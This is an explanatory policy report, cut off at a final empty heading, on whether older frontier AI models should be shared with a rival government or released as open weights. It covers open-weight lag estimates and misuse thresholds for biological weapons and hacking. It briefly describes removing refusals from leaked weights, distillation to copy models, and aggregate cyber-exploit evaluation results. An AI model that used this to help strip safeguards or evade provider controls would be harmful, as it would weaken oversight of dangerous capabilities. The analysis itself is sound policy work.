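# Giving older AI models to a rival government or releasing them to everyone

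## What it means to share an older model with one state or with everyone

A company or country that leads in artificial intelligence replaces its best model every few months. The developer can retire the old model, which still works, keep selling access to it, give it to a particular foreign government, or publish it for anyone to download. If that foreign government is a rival, as China is to the United States, the last two choices are strategic because both narrow the rival's disadvantage. They differ in who receives the model and on what terms. There is no public case of a leading state giving its rival an older frontier model ("frontier" meaning the most capable models in existence at a given time). The evidence therefore comes from related cases, and interpreting them correctly requires defining a few terms that people often use loosely.

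### Weights, and what holding them allows

A language model predicts text through a long series of calculations. Software cuts text into fragments, turns each fragment into a list of numbers, and multiplies those lists by large tables of numbers, layer after layer, until the last layer gives a probability for every fragment that might come next. The numbers in the tables are called weights. They start at random values, and training adjusts them over trillions of fragments so that the model predicts better. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the model is essentially a very large file that the developer owns.

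A model's file size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a drive costing a few hundred dollars and can be sent over a ten-gigabit connection in under half an hour. Developing a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in chips, electricity and salaries, but another copy costs about as much as the drive. Giving a model away is closer to giving away a recipe than a fighter jet, because the donor keeps its own copy.

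Running the copy requires at least enough chips to hold those two terabytes in working memory, which means twenty-five chips with 80 gigabytes each. Rounding every weight to half a byte reduces that to seven chips, at some loss of quality. A government has such chips and most private individuals don't, though a criminal group with money can rent them.

Whoever has the file and the chips to run the model can also train it further on their own data, train away its refusals, install it on a network with no outside connection, and make more copies. Most people who use AI can do none of this because they have only hosted access, which means they send questions to computers the provider controls and receive answers back. The provider can read a question, decline it, keep a record of it, or close the account. When the American company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used separate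 AI systems to detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and passed those requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also required all traffic to be retained for 30 days. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered the company to limit the model to US citizens, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A provider cannot withdraw a model from someone who has their own copy of the file.

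A customer with only hosted access can still copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to build competing models this way "in authoritarian countries", and Fable 5 has filters to detect them. Distillation produces a new set of weights that usually imitates the original imperfectly, so the customer slowly gains part of what someone with the original weights has on the first day.

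### Lag and generation

People measure "older" in two ways. One is lag, the time between a developer's first use of a model and the moment the developer shares it. Developers often use a model internally before announcing it, so an outsider who counts from the launch date will underestimate the lag. The other is generation, where a previous-generation model is the one that the developer's current best model replaced. Lag and generation do not always go together, as the models that Anthropic released in 2026 under the name Claude Mythos show.

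Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) described a "striking leap" in test scores. Anthropic let only a small group of vetted organisations use the model because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In mid-May, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute said that a newer version of Mythos had carried out cyberattacks the earlier version could not, according to a news brief that ran alongside The Information's *Anthropic's Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It's Also a Budget Buster*. The name Mythos therefore already covered two levels of ability. Mythos 5 followed on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

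Anthropic's descriptions leave it unclear how many generations its April, June and November models represent. Its June system card called Mythos 5 and Fable 5 two configurations of "a new large language model", but Anthropic told existing customers to expect something "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview, the April model, at less than half the price. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* says Fable 5 opened the company's fifth model generation, which would put 5, 5.1 and 5.2 together and leave the April model outside the numbering. The same page advertises Fable 5.2 as the "next generation of intelligence". The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* placed Mythos 5 in the fifth generation but also described it as "no longer in preview", as if it were the finished version of the April model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level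 model for general use* (2026) treated the April and June releases as the same model.

Replacement is a better test of a new generation because anyone can apply it without relying on a version number. By that test, the three models belong to three generations, and Mythos 5.1 adds a fourth. But the gains between generations vary widely. Anthropic itself describes the gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 as slight. From Mythos 5.1 to 5.2, it reports that scores on two cybersecurity tests rose from 61.7% to 76.3% (CyScenarioBench) and from 78.3% to 89.6% (CVE Rediscovery).

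Neither a rule to share the previous generation nor a rule to share anything more than five months old would keep the gap in ability steady, which is presumably what a donor cares about. The first rule would have released Mythos Preview in June 2026, nine weeks after its launch, when it was nearly level with the best model Anthropic offered. In early December, the same rule would release Mythos 5.1, three months old and well behind on hacking tests. The five-month rule would have kept back the whole Mythos line in June, but in December it would release Mythos 5, which Anthropic had by then replaced twice.

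A model can also improve after it is handed over. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in ability come increasingly from work done after a model's initial training, including refining it for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power on each answer. A recipient with the weights can do both, so the donor can choose how old a model to hand over but has much less control over how good it will be a year later.

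### Three ways to give a model to one government

Targeted transfer means giving a model, or access to it, to one named government. It can take three forms, which differ mainly in where the weights are stored.

With hosted access, the model's weights stay with the donor. The recipient's officials log in to use the model, much as the vetted organisations do with Mythos. No rival state is among those organisations, and Albergotti noted that Anthropic prohibits use of its products from within China. Even if the donor granted access, the recipient would have reason to hesitate, because the donor could read whatever the recipient's ministries typed. A security service looking for weaknesses in its own power grid, for example, would reveal them to its main adversary.

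A second form puts the weights in the recipient's own data centre, on hardware the donor can still lock. The weights arrive encrypted, and each chip uses a built-in secret key to decrypt them only inside the processor. Before the model starts, the machine has to prove to the donor's server that it is running approved software, and it then receives a permit that lasts, say, thirty days. If the donor stops issuing permits, the model stops. This design could keep the recipient's questions private while letting the donor shut the model down. But it fails if the recipient breaks the lock, and the recipient would be a state with laboratories, money and unlimited time alone with the chips.

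The third form is bare weights, an ordinary file with no lock and no connection back to the donor. The recipient can physically do anything with it that the donor could, regardless of what the two sides have agreed about its use.

These forms of sharing differ in how much control the donor gives up, and in that respect handing bare weights to a single government is closer to publishing them than to hosting the model for that government. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis of a longer study from the research institute GovAI, separates sharing access to AI systems from sharing the resources for developing them, such as computing power, datasets and training know-how. It associates access with the need to prevent malicious use, and development resources with the further worry that powerful dual-use technology will spread. Hosted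 access fits the first category, while bare weights belong partly to both. They don't contain the training recipe, so the recipient can't simply produce the next model in the series, but it can build on the one it has, study its design and use it without limit to generate training material for its own models.

### Public release, and some cases near the border

Public release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. News coverage uses the phrase more loosely. When Axios wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic was releasing a public version of a model it had recently thought too disruptive, it meant that any customer could now buy hosted access to that version, Fable 5. The weights stayed on computers the company controls.

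A transfer to ten governments is the easiest of the awkward cases to classify. It is ten targeted transfers, because the list of recipients is closed and the donor can set separate terms for each. With bare weights, however, the list doesn't stay closed for long, since one leak is enough to open it. If each recipient has an independent chance *p* of leaking the file in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 5% chance each, ten recipients together have a 40% chance of a leak within the year. The 5% is only an illustration, but the combined risk matters at any plausible value. Hosted access carries no such risk, because the governments never receive the file.

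A recipient of bare weights can publish them whenever it chooses, turning a targeted transfer into a public release, perhaps with the safeguards already stripped out. This is not far-fetched with China as the recipient. Stan (2026) observed in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that the country has spent a year promoting cheap, open AI to the rest of the world. Once the weights are published, no one can recall them and make them exclusive again.

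The last case is a public licence that forbids some users, such as foreign armed forces. This is still public release, because the licence binds only people whom a court can reach and who have something to lose there. It does not stop a rival's defence ministry from getting the file. A download page that checks identities first is more like a transfer to a very long list of recipients, so the calculation above for long lists applies to it.

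### Why anyone would share with a rival

One strategic motive for sharing, according to Clare and colleagues, is that it may calm a dangerous race by making it seem less bad to come second. Let *W* be what a state expects if it wins the race and *L* what it expects if it loses. The wider the gap *W* − *L*, the more reason the state has to hurry and skimp on safety. Giving the loser an older model raises *L* and so narrows the gap. Theft has a similar effect. If there is a chance *q* that the loser steals the winner's weights and both sides then end up in the same position, the gap shrinks to (1 − *q*)(*W* − *L*), so a 50% chance of theft halves it. A winner that secures its weights pushes *q* towards zero and restores the full gap, which gives both sides more to race for. The winner still has reason to prevent theft, because a thief takes the newest model and can pass it to anyone. But the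 lead state could secure its current model and give back some of the reassurance by releasing an older one when it chooses. How well this works depends on how much an older model adds to *L*. If the rival fears the newest system, getting last year's may not reassure it much, and Clare and colleagues also warn that wider access can intensify competitive pressure. Formal models of sharing are attempts to work out which effect is stronger.

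### The request for Mythos in Singapore

The closest thing to a real test came in April 2026, when a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos and the company refused. This happened at a closed meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institution. The meeting was a Track 2 dialogue, an unofficial format that sometimes prepares the ground for official talks. The New York Times broke the story in May. Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, relaying that report, adds that the White House National Security Council reacted with alarm and that US officials told the Times Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The claim about Beijing's approval is an inference by one side's officials. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese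 Access to Restricted "Mythos" AI Model*, also drawing on the Times, says Anthropic refused on the spot, at a time when only 40 American and British institutions had access.

The think tank asked for Anthropic's newest model, which was then only weeks old. Neither account specifies whether it wanted a login or the weights. The episode is decent evidence that people close to the Chinese government wanted access enough to ask an American company for it in person, and that Washington treated the request alone as a security matter. Because the model was new, the episode is poor evidence of how either side would treat one that had been replaced twice.

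The refusal was consistent with the company's wider position. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* describes a policy paper in which Anthropic urged democracies to defend their lead in computing power. Carnegie, which had hosted the meeting, also showed little interest in a large bargain. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for Carnegie just before the two presidents' May summit, called a deal leading to broad détente in AI "neither realistic nor desirable". Singer wanted the two governments to compare methods for testing models for extreme risks, but to withhold any specialist knowledge trained into models in fields such as biology. A model's weights contain what it learned in training, so that limit would seem to rule out sharing the bare weights of any model trained on such knowledge,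 however old.

On 9 June Anthropic offered its partners Mythos 5 as an upgrade. Mythos Preview, the model it had refused to share in Singapore, thus became a previous-generation model after nine weeks. No one has reported an offer of it to China since. In August Stan described Chinese officials as privately worried that Mythos, which they still could not get, might become an offensive cyber weapon. Access to Mythos Preview would have only partly addressed that worry. It could have helped Chinese engineers find some flaws, but they would still have been exposed to any others that its successors could find.

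## How much an older model adds to what anyone can already download

Sharing an older model gives people new abilities only if it is better than the models they already have. For the public, that means better than the best open-weight model. A rival government can download that model too, but it may also have better models of its own, including some that its laboratories have never released. Sharing a model that is no better than what the recipients already have might still have diplomatic value.

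If open-weight models take *g* months to match a new frontier model (the open-weight gap), and the donor shares that model *ℓ* months after launch, the public has a better model than it could otherwise download for *g* − *ℓ* months, or for no time if *ℓ* is larger. With a seven-month gap, a model shared after three months stays ahead of open models for about four months, while one shared after twelve months adds nothing because open models caught up five months earlier. Published estimates count the gap from a model's public launch, so *ℓ* must be counted from launch too.

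For a rival, let *c* be the number of months its own laboratories need to reach the same level. The rival can use its own model or the open one, whichever arrives first, so it gains for min(*g*, *c*) − *ℓ* months. That is never longer than the public gains, and it may be shorter. Suppose Chinese laboratories privately reach a level in five months and open models reach it in seven. An American model published after six months would then give a hospital in Brazil, or a criminal gang, one month of something better, but would give the Chinese government nothing.

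An older model has to be more capable to be worth using through hosted access than as downloadable weights. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Chinese institutions want to hold the weights because only then can ministries, banks and the armed forces run a model offline and train it on classified data, with no foreign provider able to cut them off. Hosted access to an American model that only matched a downloadable Chinese one would therefore be worse than the download.

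### How far open models trail

Most published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones use the same basic method. The researcher takes the best open model at some date, scores it on a set of tests, and finds when closed models reached that level. The estimates still range from about two to ten months.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. In an update covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled test results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those runs. That is a generous test, and when Epoch AI instead required the open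 model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The choice of test matters for models such as Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026. It scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5), but its margin of error runs from 148 to 159, so it could plausibly match later models too.

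The newest figure, from Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, is lower. It uses the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The gap drops when a strong open model appears and then grows by a day every day until the next one, so measuring at release gives a low number. In June 2026 yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measured at release on another Artificial Analysis index and got 2 to 3.5 months, down from nearly ten in December 2024. Epoch AI averaged over every day in its period, so its figure also includes the growth between releases.

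The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 put the gap at under a year. It reviews other people's research, and its estimate is broad enough to be consistent with every figure here.

The estimated gap between models depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of date. Z.ai, another Chinese company, published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. By yaroslavvb's count, it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and judged GLM-5.2 equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2.

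Some of that spread probably comes from developers tuning their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too small, since open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around spring 2026, tried to measure the effect with nine public and eight private benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public ones and by eight to ten on the private ones. The larger figure may be somewhat inflated, because companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which lowers their scores. Even so, a donor who relied on public benchmarks could think open models had caught up with an old model several months before they had.

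In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. On simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack unaided, it only matched a model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a cyber gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

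The table applies the arithmetic to these estimates. "Lead" means how long a shared model would stay ahead of anything the public could download.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap | Lead if shared after 3 months | Lead if shared after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, on one day | 3 months | None | None |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability, daily average | 4 months (6 on the strict test) | 1 month (3) | None |
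| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | 1 to 4 months | Up to 1 month |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | 3 to 4 months | Up to 1 month |
| *How far behind are open models?*, spring 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 5 to 7 months | 2 to 4 months |

A model shared after twelve months has no lead over what anyone can already download on any row of the table. The estimates disagree about whether models between three and ten months old still have one, and most previous-generation models are that old. Fable 5.1 was three months old in early December, and Anthropic had already replaced it. By Raschka's measure, releasing it then would have given the public nothing better than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

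### Kimi K3 and the gap between China and the United States

The open-weight gap (*g*) and the China-US gap (*c*) are different measures, though people often quote them as one number. They are close at the moment because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The best open American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's count, about three months further back than the leading Chinese model. Some Chinese models are closed, and if those were much better than the open ones, *c* would be much smaller than *g*.

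The limited evidence suggests that the models Chinese companies keep closed are no better than those anyone can download. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba kept the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 closed. A preview of it scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot made free to download the same day. This comparison covers only models that outsiders could test, and Chinese laboratories may have better ones in-house, as American laboratories do.

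The best-known recent estimate of how far China trails the United States in AI followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Days after the weights came out, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that China was staying around six to eight months behind. McGuire gave no method, so the figure is best read as an informed judgement. If it is right, an American model shared with Beijing after three months could be ahead of Chinese laboratories' own models for three to five months, unless open models from elsewhere matched it sooner.

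Kimi K3's results vary widely from one test to another. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Only those two models ranked above it on Artificial Analysis's main index. Raschka estimates that it was 95 days behind at release.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments, found Kimi K3's hacking ability much further from the frontier. Each model had to turn 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average,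 and Kimi K3 on none. On a simulated company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours to break into, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest models did so in six or seven.

McGuire read this assessment as placing Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber. But an average lag hides the fact that the best open model had just failed all 41 attempts to take over a browser in this way. In July 2026, an American model, even one several months old, would therefore have been a great help to someone who wanted to do that, but would have added little for someone who wanted help with ordinary programming.

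Averages are especially poor guides after a sudden jump. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of its largest gains ever in hacking ability, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The open models in its July study matched closed models released before that jump, and the institute warned that its estimated gap of four to seven months did not predict how long open models would take to reproduce the jump. Raschka's method, which gives the smallest gap, compares open models only with closed models that the public could use. It therefore leaves out restricted models such as the Mythos line, where the question of sharing is most serious.

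Open models have since gained some of the relevant skills. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. An older American model that could do no more than this would therefore add little, although starting from a published fix is easier than finding a flaw from scratch.

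There seems to be no public estimate of the gap for biology, and UK AISI says its cyber results can't be used as one. The gap could be two months or fifteen. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, but refusal rates don't measure whether a model can answer correctly. A donor would have to test the model it meant to share against the best open model at the time, then assess separately whether any advantage crosses a misuse threshold, the level at which a model materially helps someone cause severe harm.

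### Whether the gap will last

The gap has grown by some estimates and shrunk by others. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four, while UK AISI's cyber estimate fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a straight line through the gap on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin meant this half as a joke, and also showed that the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's analysis, published on 3 December 2026, put the gap at 93 days on the related index.

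Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has the data for another such forecast. It uses measurements from the evaluation group METR of the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The closed models' limit is 1.74 times the open models', which puts open models about 4.4 months behind. But the open models' limit doubles every 3.9 months and the closed models' every 5.5. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though Dborin's line is a good reason not to count on that.

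The gap also depends on what China can get from the United States. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned American chips in Thailand and answers distilled from American models to train Kimi K3. McGuire, who repeats the charge, expects the American lead to grow within a year. China's shortage of computing capacity makes that plausible, and a wider gap would keep every shared model useful for longer.

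A bigger change would come if China stopped publishing its strongest models. At a court-sponsored roundtable in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers, according to Cheung and Wang: a simple filing for basic models, a security review for frontier models, and in principle no open release for models that bear on national security. That summer, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Reuters' sources said the limits might cover only future models. Z.ai then chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights, though only for two weeks, while it tested and strengthened safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good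 at hacking* (2026).

On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad but exempt access through an online service. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft targets the highest-ranked models, which set the open-weight gap. The proposal is not a ban. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week a state-linked media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the proposal.

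Beijing has good reasons to let the releases continue, because they win foreign users and let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to Chinese models. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because few people have the computing power to run them at scale, and the United States, which has that power, already has better models. This is the counterfactual test applied from China's side. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that Chinese officials may expect new dangers to appear first in American models, which would give them time to block a release. In August, Webster thought Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control, and the October draft looks like an attempt to keep both.

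If Beijing did stop the releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available, because nobody can recall weights that are already out. The gap between open models and the frontier would then grow by a day each day until someone else's open model passed it. On Raschka's figures, the next best open models are American and about six months behind the frontier. If they kept that distance, they would reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's level in late February 2027, when the gap would have doubled from three months to six. A frontier model published three months after launch would then be three months ahead of the best open model, whereas now it would have no lead.

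If China stopped publishing its models, its position would barely change, because its ministries and companies would still have them. An American release meant to reassure China would therefore help it no more than before. The release would help everyone else more, including criminals, because they could no longer download China's new models.

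## Whether a model one generation old is still dangerous

An older model can be better than anything available for download and still be harmless. It becomes a security problem only if it passes a misuse threshold. The leading American developers have defined such thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for hacking, and they publish which models they judge to have passed them.

### Where developers put the thresholds

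Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model passes CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It passes CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon with effects as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse. A model meets this second test if it lets a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs do work for which, with only the best AI of 2023, they would have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

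OpenAI also has two levels, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. According to definitions quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, a High model in biology gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. For hacking, a High model removes existing bottlenecks for attackers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

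The dates in these definitions matter because they keep the comparison fixed. If OpenAI compared each model with whatever novices could download at the time, every new open model would make the definitions harder for the next one to meet, and models could become far more dangerous without any of them meeting the definitions. With a 2021 baseline, a model that meets a definition now will still meet it in 2030.

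The threshold to watch depends on who will receive the model. China has thousands of trained biologists and chemists, so a model that only helps people with undergraduate degrees would add little to what its government can do. For a transfer to Beijing, the first thresholds to check are therefore CB-2 and the hacking thresholds. CB-1 becomes important if the model leaks, and it matters from the first day of a public release.

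### Why a lag only postpones the problem

Always sharing the previous-generation model only delays the first dangerous release by one generation, because the capability threshold is fixed while the frontier keeps moving. Suppose a donor follows this rule and its sixth generation is the first to pass CB-1. When the sixth generation launches, the donor shares the fifth, which is below the threshold. When the seventh launches, it shares the sixth, and every model it shares from then on is past the threshold. A rule based on time has the same weakness, since a six-month lag only delays the first dangerous release by six months.

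The level of capability needed to cause severe harm may rise during the lag, because defences can improve, but this argument assumes it stays the same. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, accounts for this in its definition of a threshold. It treats a model as too dangerous when the combination of its abilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which they can use it exceeds what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable in three years.

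A simple calculation shows how much this could help. If frontier models improve at a rate *g*, and better defences raise the level of capability needed to cause harm at a slower rate *r* on the same scale, then a model *ℓ* months behind the frontier becomes dangerous *ℓ* / (1 − *r*/*g*) months after the frontier does. A six-month lag delays the danger by twelve months if defences improve half as fast as AI, and by five years if they improve nine-tenths as fast. If defences keep pace with AI, an older model that starts below the harmful level stays below it.

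Defences can improve quickly against hacking. Anthropic gave the Mythos models to organisations that maintain critical software, and later extended the programme to about 150 more in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. If they fix a flaw during the lag, a shared model can't exploit it on an updated machine. But many machines stay out of date for months, and GLM-5.3 could already turn published fixes into attacks on browsers that had not yet received them. Programmers also keep writing software with new flaws. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to guard against all of them, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers in the short term.

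In biology, *r* is probably close to zero over a lag of a few months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. Some defences are cheaper than vaccines. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), suggests that companies selling made-to-order DNA could check orders and customers much more strictly, and that this might remove most of the risk from amateurs. Greenblatt does not expect it to do the same once models can help with advanced weapons research. A donor could reasonably delay sharing until a measure like that is in place, but waiting six months does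 not put it in place.

A company can also change its written thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it announced that Mythos 5 did not meet the new definition. The company said it wanted the definition to match more closely the threat it worries about, but the revision did not change what the model could do. A promise to share only models below a threshold is weaker if the donor can rewrite the threshold.

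A newer model is also not always more dangerous, because developers sell large and small models side by side. Anthropic found its smaller Sonnet 5 much worse at hacking than Mythos 5, and judged that Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise build biological weapons. The argument about lags applies to successive versions of a developer's best model. A donor with several model lines could choose a recent model from a weaker line.

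### How Anthropic has treated its older Mythos models

Anthropic has replaced the first Mythos model three times since April, so its conduct shows whether it thinks an older model becomes safe to release.

| Model | Launch | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Probably past CB-1 | Strong enough for Anthropic to keep it off general sale | Vetted partners, for defence |
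| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Treated as past CB-1; short of CB-2, but a close call | Modestly better than Mythos Preview | Vetted partners, with a separate programme planned for biologists |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Past CB-1; short of CB-2, with some uncertainty | 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, 78.3% on CVE Rediscovery | Vetted people and organisations |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Restricted as "highly capable" in biology research | 76.3% and 89.6% on the same tests | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

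Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, according to *Section 1* of a wiki summarising the model's system card. The public heard of the model six weeks later. The same section says Anthropic restricted it because of its hacking ability, not because the *Responsible Scaling Policy* required it. Anthropic thought the model had probably passed CB-1 as well, according to the wiki's *CB Threat Models* page.

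It was unclear whether Mythos 5 had reached the higher biological threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model was too weak at coming up with ideas and recovering from serious mistakes to replace most world-class experts. But it thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. It also thought the model might already be able to replace top experts in a few areas.

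None of the older models has gone on general sale without safeguards. Security teams still have to apply to use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 still describes the abilities of Mythos Preview as advanced enough for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, seven months and three replacements after that model appeared. Anthropic also still vets customers who would pay for the older models, which is some evidence that they remain dangerous, because vetting reduces its sales. Its not publishing the weights is weaker evidence, because a company has commercial reasons not to give away its old models.

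Anthropic's ordinary models now have the abilities that led it to restrict Mythos. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench and 81.3% on CVE Rediscovery, beating Mythos 5.1 on both. Anthropic did not train Opus 5, released in July, specifically for hacking, and attributes any hacking skill it has to general improvement. It also treats Opus 5 as past CB-1. So a donor can't avoid the problem by holding back one specialised line and sharing the rest.

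The biological concern also goes back well before Mythos. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training make biological weapons. OpenAI began treating a model as High in biology that July. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not exclude meaningful help to novices. In December 2026, a donor that wanted an American frontier model clearly below the biological thresholds would therefore need one about a year and a half old. By every estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier, free models surpassed models of that age long ago.

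However, "could not rule out" is a weaker finding than "passed", and cautious companies may have labelled some harmless models as dangerous. In mid-2025 Greenblatt put the chance that OpenAI's o3 could substantially help amateurs at perhaps 35%. If the early warnings were false alarms, models became dangerous in biology more recently, and a somewhat newer model would be safe to share.

A developer's models can go from well below a threshold for hacking ability to past it in about a year. In August 2025, OpenAI's researchers judged every model they had evaluated to be clearly below High. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Under a previous-generation rule, OpenAI would have released a model rated High for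 hacking when it launched Astra, and it would release Astra when it launched Astra's successor.

### What the experiments found

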